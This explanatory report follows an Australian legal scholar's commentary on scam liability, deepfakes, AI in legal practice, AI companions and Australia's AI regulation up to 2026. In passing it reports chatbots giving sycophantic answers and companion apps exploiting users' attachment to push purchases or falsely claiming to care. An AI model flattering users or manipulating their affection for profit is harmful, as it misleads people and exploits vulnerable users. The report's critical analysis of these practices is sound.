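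How much a victim gets back will depend largely on rules the government has not yet finalised. Treasury's *Internal Dispute Resolution under the Scams Prevention Framework* (2026) proposes automatic repayment of verified losses below A$3,000, because investigating a small claim can cost more than paying it. Most scam complaints are for less than A$3,000, but these complaints account for only a small fraction of the money lost.

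For larger losses, repayment depends on whether a firm broke the rules. Suppose a deepfake advertisement on social media persuades Priya to transfer A$30,000 to a fake investment fund. If her bank and the platform both breached their duties, each would normally pay her A$15,000. If only the bank did, it would pay the full A$30,000. If neither did, she would get nothing under the framework. The British scheme is more generous, offering up to £85,000 (about A$162,000), according to Information Age's *Scammed?*. CHOICE wanted Australia to make firms reimburse victims by default and then divide the cost among themselves.

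AI toolmakers are not among the designated sectors. Under Treasury's proposal, a bank or platform that broke the rules could not reduce its payment by blaming an unregulated company. That protects Priya from an argument about who else was at fault. But the framework gives toolmakers no financial reason to make their products harder to misuse, so the gap that Paterson identified remains on this point.

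### The case against wider liability

Banks do not oppose the framework as a whole. Martin reports in *ABA backs tough new scam rules targeting banks and big tech* that the Australian Banking Association welcomed the draft rules as a step towards a defence involving every industry that scammers use. The banks have a fair point. If they alone had to cover the losses, social media companies could keep earning money from scam ads.

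The Act's broad definition of a consumer also raised concern that banks might owe duties to everyone. The draft rules would limit those duties to people who deal directly with the bank or who make a payment to it or receive one from it. Stricter checks will also sometimes stop an honest customer's payment, such as a house deposit, so the draft code would require banks to undo their mistakes as soon as practicable.

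Platforms object that nobody can catch every scam. MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026) reports that Meta, in an American lawsuit over scam ads, argued that its terms of service do not promise "the impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users. This is a reasonable objection to a law that punishes honest mistakes, as section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law can, but a much weaker one to a duty to take reasonable steps, which a platform can meet even if some scams get through. In 2024, Paterson accepted that no safeguard would be entirely effective, but thought slowing the fakes down would still reduce harm.

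### People whose faces the fakes use

Deepfakes also harm the people they imitate. In early 2024, sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread on the social network X, where one image attracted almost 47 million views. ‘Picture to burn’, Paterson's article on the case in *Pursuit*, explained that every Australian state and territory except Tasmania had specific offences for intimate image abuse, which might cover deepfakes. The eSafety Commissioner, the online safety regulator, could order platforms to remove the images. People who ignored such an order or posted intimate images without consent faced civil penalties of up to A$156,500, which went to the government rather than the victim.

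Victims seeking compensation faced the same difficulty as fraud victims, since the image's creator was usually impossible to find. Defamation law was also poorly suited to these cases because it protects reputation. Paterson doubted whether an image that everyone acknowledges is fake would damage a reputation in the legal sense, even if it humiliated the person shown. She saw the core harm as the lack of consent and the social attitudes that tolerate this use of intimate images.

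The law has since moved closer to that view. Since September 2024 it has been a federal crime to share sexual deepfakes of an adult without consent, punishable by up to six years in prison. Australians can now also sue for serious invasions of privacy without having to show damage to their reputation. But the law firm Gadens warns that victims may still be unable to identify a deepfake's creator, and that no court has decided whether people who repost one are liable under the new law.

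In late 2024 a deepfake video advertisement on Facebook showed Jonathan Shaw, a Melbourne diabetes specialist, calling doctors who prescribed the standard drug metformin "idiots" and promoting a supplement in its place. Meta took nine days to remove it after Shaw's institute reported it, according to ABC News' *Scammers using AI-generated videos of doctors to peddle supplements* (2024). Shaw told Whitehead (2025), in *Deepfake technology exploited a well known endocrinologist’s trust and authority*, that ordinary complaints seemed to achieve nothing but a copyright complaint worked within two or three hours.

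Commenting on the case in AusDoc's *Can doctors do anything about the deepfake medical misinformation threat?*, Paterson said that impersonated doctors have some legal options but that using them can be complicated and frustrating. Shaw's copyright complaint supports her point, because his strongest practical option was a law about who may copy a video, while his more serious grievance was that someone had used his face to give patients dangerous advice. The advertisement may also have breached consumer law, since it was selling something, but that claim again requires finding a defendant.

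The new framework may help the patients more than Shaw. One of them, Michael, 79, spent A$340 on the supplement after reading a fake interview with another doctor. His loss is well below the proposed A$3,000 threshold. But the government also proposes that misleading conduct by legitimate businesses should not count as a scam, so a claim like his could depend on whether the seller counts as a legitimate business. Shaw estimated that dealing with the video had taken more than A$10,000 worth of his and his colleagues' time, which automatic repayment of money lost to scammers would not cover.

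## 2025 and 2026: AI in legal work, AI companions and the case for new rules

In June 2025 Paterson turned to the use of generative AI in her own profession. Lim and Paterson discussed an American insurance dispute, *Snell v United Specialty Insurance Co*, in which the appeal judge Kevin Newsom considered whether "landscaping" included installing a trampoline. Courts usually give the words of a contract their ordinary meaning. Newsom consulted three dictionaries, got three very different answers and asked ChatGPT. (The court ended up deciding the appeal on another ground.)

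Lim and Paterson concluded that AI is no more authoritative than any other source on ordinary meaning, although ChatGPT has some appeal as a guide because its developers trained it on far more writing than any judge has read. They pointed out that chatbots can be sycophantic, giving whatever answer the question suggests the user wants. Dictionary editors also document their methods, whereas outsiders don't know what went into the training data of the free chatbots. Newsom was cautious about AI too, calling it "one tool among many".

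A judge could guard against sycophancy by asking the question in several ways and publishing the replies. Both sides should also see those replies before the judgment, because a lawyer can't challenge a source the judge consulted privately.

### Why invented cases still reach courts

Specialist legal tools use retrieval-augmented generation to try to prevent hallucinations. When a lawyer asks a question, the software searches a collection of judgments and statutes, then passes the relevant extracts to a language model, which writes an answer with links to them. In her March 2026 podcast with the Law Institute of Victoria, Paterson said such tools save lawyers a lot of time on summaries, emails and preliminary research. She saw this as a starting point for work that needs a lawyer's judgment.

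Retrieval reduces errors without eliminating them. The search may find the wrong case, or the model may misdescribe the right one, for instance by presenting a losing argument as the court's decision. Some vendors nevertheless advertised their products as free of hallucinations. *Hallucination-Free* (Magesh et al., 2025) tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found that each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. These figures are a good reason to distrust the advertising, though they are not a reliable guide to current error rates because the companies have had time to improve their products.

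Paterson cited a database listing 853 cases worldwide in which courts had identified false references. She used to think the lawyers responsible didn't know about AI hallucinations. After so much publicity, she said, a lawyer would have to be "living under a rock" not to know, and she now suspected that many don't take the time to check. That is plausible, but the database isn't enough to confirm it, because it includes people who represented themselves and, as Paterson acknowledged, nobody knows how many errors courts have missed or how often lawyers use AI without trouble.

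If she is right about time, more warnings will do little. If a tool saves a lawyer three hours of research but checking its citations takes one, the real saving is two hours, and a firm that plans for three is encouraging its staff to skip the check. Paterson thought the clickable references in newer tools made checking faster, but lawyers have to read the passage as well as confirm that the case exists. AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle* quotes a US appeals court as saying that the problem is now often false quotations from real cases.

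Paterson found it hard to say how the profession should regulate a technology it was still learning to use. She thought lawyers could take guidance for now from their existing duties, including the duty to use care and skill and their duties to the client and the court. Senior lawyers have these duties too, and need to ask how their juniors produced the work they rely on. This seems a sensible answer for lawyers, who have professional regulators and can lose their right to practise, but it would be less reassuring in an industry without either safeguard.

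Paterson said that courts were receiving very long AI-written documents from people without lawyers, but that using AI was a reasonable choice for someone whose alternative was no help at all. She wanted technologists, courts and lawyers to design tools that guide people through the court process. One modest precedent is the legal charity Justice Connect's tool that translates people's descriptions of their problems into legal terms so that staff can refer them to the right service.

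Paterson was more worried about software that makes predictions about people. Some American courts use a system called COMPAS to estimate whether an offender will commit another crime. She said it tends to rate black offenders as higher risk, partly because of historical policing patterns, and that people don't really know what factors it uses. Lawyers therefore can't check its scores as easily as they can look up a suspicious citation.

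### Friendship for sale

By 2026 Paterson was also commenting on AI companions, chatbots that people use as friends, confidants or romantic partners. *Lonely or curious?* (Rogers, 2026) reports that 8.6% of Australian adults have used chatbots for companionship or romance. According to UTS (2026), the eSafety Commissioner found that 8% of Australians aged 10 to 17, or about 200,000 children, had used a dedicated AI companion.

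Paterson told Rogers that a companion isn't really a friend, because the user has bought it, which makes the relationship less authentic. Payment alone seems a weak objection, since people also pay therapists and carers, some of whom care about them a great deal. A better objection is that the company can alter the companion whenever it likes. In 2023 the companion app Replika abruptly removed its erotic features, and some users said they felt as if they had lost a wife. Paterson (2025) notes in *AI Mimicking and Interpreting Humans* that some users don't seem to understand that the supplier can change the product at will.

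She also warned that companies can use people's affection for AI companions to increase sales, in effect telling users, "If you really love me, you'll spend more." In *AI Mimicking and Interpreting Humans*, she argues that pressure on users to act against their own interests would conflict with existing doctrines such as undue influence. But Paterson and Bant (2026) point out in *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions* that AI is not sentient and that the doctrine generally applies to influence between humans. It seems more useful to ask what the company designed the companion to do, since the company keeps the money. The proposed ban on unfair trading practices might also cover such sales tactics.

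Paterson was also concerned that people who get used to agreeable companions may find real people harder to deal with. We don't choose our friends' personalities, and meeting them involves physical cues that an app can't provide. She also feared that a companion that lets its user down could damage the user's trust in people. These are reasonable hypotheses, but Paterson said the risks were still unclear because research takes time.

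Some users disagree with Paterson about the value of these relationships. Alaina Winters, a retired American communication professor, paid US$300 for lifetime access to a Replika companion called Lucas 13 months after her wife died. She considers him her husband and writes a blog about their life together. She plainly knows that Lucas is software and that she paid for him, so those facts alone don't show that she is making a mistake.

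### Do companions make people lonelier?

Paterson told Rogers that, according to existing studies, people who interact with an AI companion feel less lonely in the short term but end up lonelier in the long term. The evidence for the short-term benefit is fairly good. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) reports experiments in which talking to a companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. The chatbot also reduced loneliness in a week-long experiment, but a week is too short to test her claim about the long term.

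A longer experiment gives her some support. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks through text or one of two voice versions, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, to depend on it more and to socialise less with others.

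However, participants largely decided how much to use the chatbot, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the reverse. The study also had no group that went without a chatbot, and it tested ChatGPT rather than an app sold as a companion. The randomised comparison closest to Paterson's claim found that personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones did, but somewhat less dependent on the chatbot.

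Her claim about the long term is therefore stronger than this evidence supports. Paterson was more careful in 2025, when she wrote that an artificial relationship "may escalate rather than reduce loneliness", citing research on Replika by Ciriello and colleagues. To settle the matter, researchers would need to give some lonely people an AI companion for many months, give others none, and compare how lonely the two groups are. Until then, Paterson's advice to set a timer and limit use seems prudent, and users lose little by following it.

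### Does it help to say that a companion is a machine?

In the same interview, Paterson said that companies should have to disclose that AI companions are digital products sold for profit. Yet *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users From AI Companions* (Frei and Sparzynski, 2025) cites her as saying that users may never fully abandon the idea that a companion is "authentic or real", even when told otherwise. If so, requiring companies to disclose this might seem pointless.

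Paterson's original wording was more tentative. In *AI Mimicking and Interpreting Humans*, she asked whether AI should ever present itself as having feelings, even if its limits are disclosed. She suggested that someone might say no because people persist in believing that it has them. Her example was ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot to which people attributed feelings although they had been told it was a computer program. She treats disclosure as a minimum and doubts that it is enough. These views are consistent, because a notice can correct a false belief about what the product is without changing how the user feels about it.

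The disclosures legislators have proposed mostly concern whether the user is talking to a human. Frei and Sparzynski point out that some of these laws don't apply where the answer is already obvious, as it usually is to someone who has designed their own companion. They also cite research suggesting that people, particularly socially anxious people, may confide more in a chatbot when they know it is artificial.

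Repeated reminders that an AI companion isn't human could do harm. A New York measure requires one at least every three hours. The State News' *AI companion chatbots regulations are being reevaluated as they expand* (2026) describes the objections of two researchers, Celeste Campos-Castillo and Linnea Laestadius. Most users already know that their companion isn't human, and may confide in it because they think a machine won't judge them. A reminder could reinforce that belief and deepen their attachment. It could also distress people who turned to the chatbot because they had nobody else. But the researchers argued from related evidence in an opinion piece, and regulators would need a direct trial of reminders to know how often either effect occurs.

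Paterson's proposed disclosure is somewhat different because it concerns the company's commercial interest. A user who knows that Lucas is software may still not realise that the company profits when Lucas asks for a gift. The best time to explain this is probably at sign-up and before each purchase. That would also avoid interrupting someone in distress to tell them that their only confidant is a machine.

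### Banning claims that an AI "cares"

Paterson also told Rogers that providers should not be allowed to claim that a companion "cares" or has other human-like emotions, because such claims about the technology in use are false. According to Public Citizen's *Counterfeit Companionship* (2026), Replika's website opens by describing the product as "The AI companion who cares".

In *AI Mimicking and Interpreting Humans*, Paterson discusses a counterargument from the philosopher John Danaher. He argues that we never feel other people's emotions directly and only respond to outward signs of them, so a robot that gives the same signs is no more deceptive than a person. Paterson replies that people at least share the experience of being human, whereas most of us don't understand how an AI produces signs of feeling. Her reply is persuasive for an advertisement, because customers have to rely on the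 claim before they know the product. She accepts that the answer may change if the technology does.

Section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law might already prohibit the slogan. But a company could argue that reasonable customers understand "cares" as a figure of speech, as they would in a bank advertisement. A specific ban would rule out that argument, and Parliament could attach penalties, which section 18 alone does not carry. It would also restrict the company's marketing instead of relying on a lonely customer to remember a warning.

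The ban would need careful limits. It is easy to apply to a slogan, but harder when a user asks a chatbot to play a devoted spouse and it replies that it loves them. Prohibiting every such sentence would stop adults from taking part in fiction they had chosen. The law could instead cover advertising and require truthful answers when a user sincerely asks whether the companion has feelings.

*AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation*, by the American technology think tank ITIF, argues against going much further. It accepts clear disclosure and limits on manipulative reward systems, but opposes bans for minors, who could lose a source of support and might evade the ban anyway. It also opposes broad duties of "loyalty" or "care", arguing that companies unsure what the words require would restrict their products too much to avoid being sued. That is a real drawback, but regulators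 can reduce it by publishing specific standards. Paterson acknowledges that people often see a ban as paternalistic when the harm is neither physical nor economic, but thinks this objection is weaker where users lack understanding or choice.

Australia already has some binding rules. UTS reports that online safety codes covering AI companions took effect on 9 March 2026. The eSafety Commissioner had examined four companion services and found that they lacked meaningful age checks and did not direct users who raised suicide or self-harm to real-time human support. These failures matter even when users understand what a chatbot is.

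### Existing law or new AI duties?

Paterson's comments on lawyers and companions imply proportionate regulation, in which the burden of a rule matches the seriousness and likelihood of the harm. She was content to rely on lawyers' existing duties for now, but wanted new restrictions on companies that sell AI companions. She also argues in *AI Mimicking and Interpreting Humans* for greater scrutiny of mental health chatbots, which regulators commonly class as low risk even though their users may be in crisis. This is consistent with her earlier argument, made with Maker, that consumer law needs stronger responses where risks are significant and consumers vulnerable. None of these comments was about the National AI Plan or the policy changes that followed it.

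The government had considered going further in 2024, when it proposed mandatory guardrails. That November, a Senate committee backed dedicated, economy-wide legislation for high-risk uses of AI. The Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024) recommended defining these uses through general principles and a list that explicitly included large language models.

Opinion within government then moved against mandatory guardrails. The Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended against them in August 2025 because it feared they would discourage innovation, according to White & Case's *Australian AI Update*. Treasury's review found the Australian Consumer Law broadly able to adapt to AI. The Australian Government's *National AI Plan* (2025), released on 2 December, dropped the guardrails and relied mainly on existing law. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025),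 in *Australia’s national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, called this "a major reversal".

The best argument for existing law is that it applies whatever technology a company uses. A chain that misleads a customer about refunds is liable whether it does so through a chatbot or a printed sign, and nobody has to argue about whether its software counts as AI. In Scimex's *National AI plan shifts away from 'mandatory guardrails'* (2025), the engineer Javaan Chahl warned that a legal definition of AI could easily capture ordinary software. A definition could also be too narrow to cover simple software such as Robodebt's.

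However, much of the existing law works only after someone has suffered harm and can prove it. Dana McKay, a technology researcher also quoted by Scimex, warned that this may put a heavy burden on the people who know least about technology. Existing law also has gaps, since an AI companion could encourage a vulnerable person's delusions without making a false statement about the product or persuading anyone to buy anything. A duty to test for foreseeable dangers before release would address that harm more directly than a law about misleading conduct.

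Relying on existing law also depends on governments keeping it up to date. Rob Nicholls, a regulation researcher, told Scimex that he welcomed the idea of amending current statutes but saw little political appetite for it. ADM+S's *Australia's official plan for AI safety* similarly pointed to many "stalled and part-completed regulatory processes".

### The government's turn in July 2026

On 15 July 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced national AI standards and an Office of AI in his department to coordinate them. In *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026), Baker McKenzie expects supporting legislation to reach Parliament in early 2027. The new standards differ from the old guardrails. The most detailed commitments are about data centres, which would have to underwrite new power supplies and use water efficiently, according to the Prime Minister of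 Australia's *AI in Australia's interests*. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* also lists strong copyright protections for Australian creators.

The five consumer safety priorities that the government released on 20 July are closer to Paterson's concerns. Baker McKenzie lists them as a digital duty of care for AI companies, further privacy reform, safer use of AI at work, a review of consumer protections and a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies. The consumer review will cover purchases that AI agents make for people and surveillance pricing, which resembles the dynamic pricing that Paterson and Maker criticised in 2018.

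The digital duty of care could make the most difference to companion apps. Lander & Rogers, an Australian law firm, expects the duty to require online services and AI companies to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. For a companion app, these steps might include testing how the chatbot responds to suicidal users and checking whether its sales prompts exploit users' attachment to it. Parliament has not yet legislated the duty, so companies' obligations are still less clear than the government's intentions.

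On 20 August Parliament appointed a joint committee to examine AI's risks and opportunities and whether current laws are adequate, with a report due on 30 November 2026. From 10 December 2026, the Privacy Act will require more transparency about automated decision-making, which should make it easier for people to find out that software helped make a decision about them. Lander & Rogers notes that the new obligations are mainly about transparency. Someone who learns that software was used to refuse their application may still need another law to get the decision changed.
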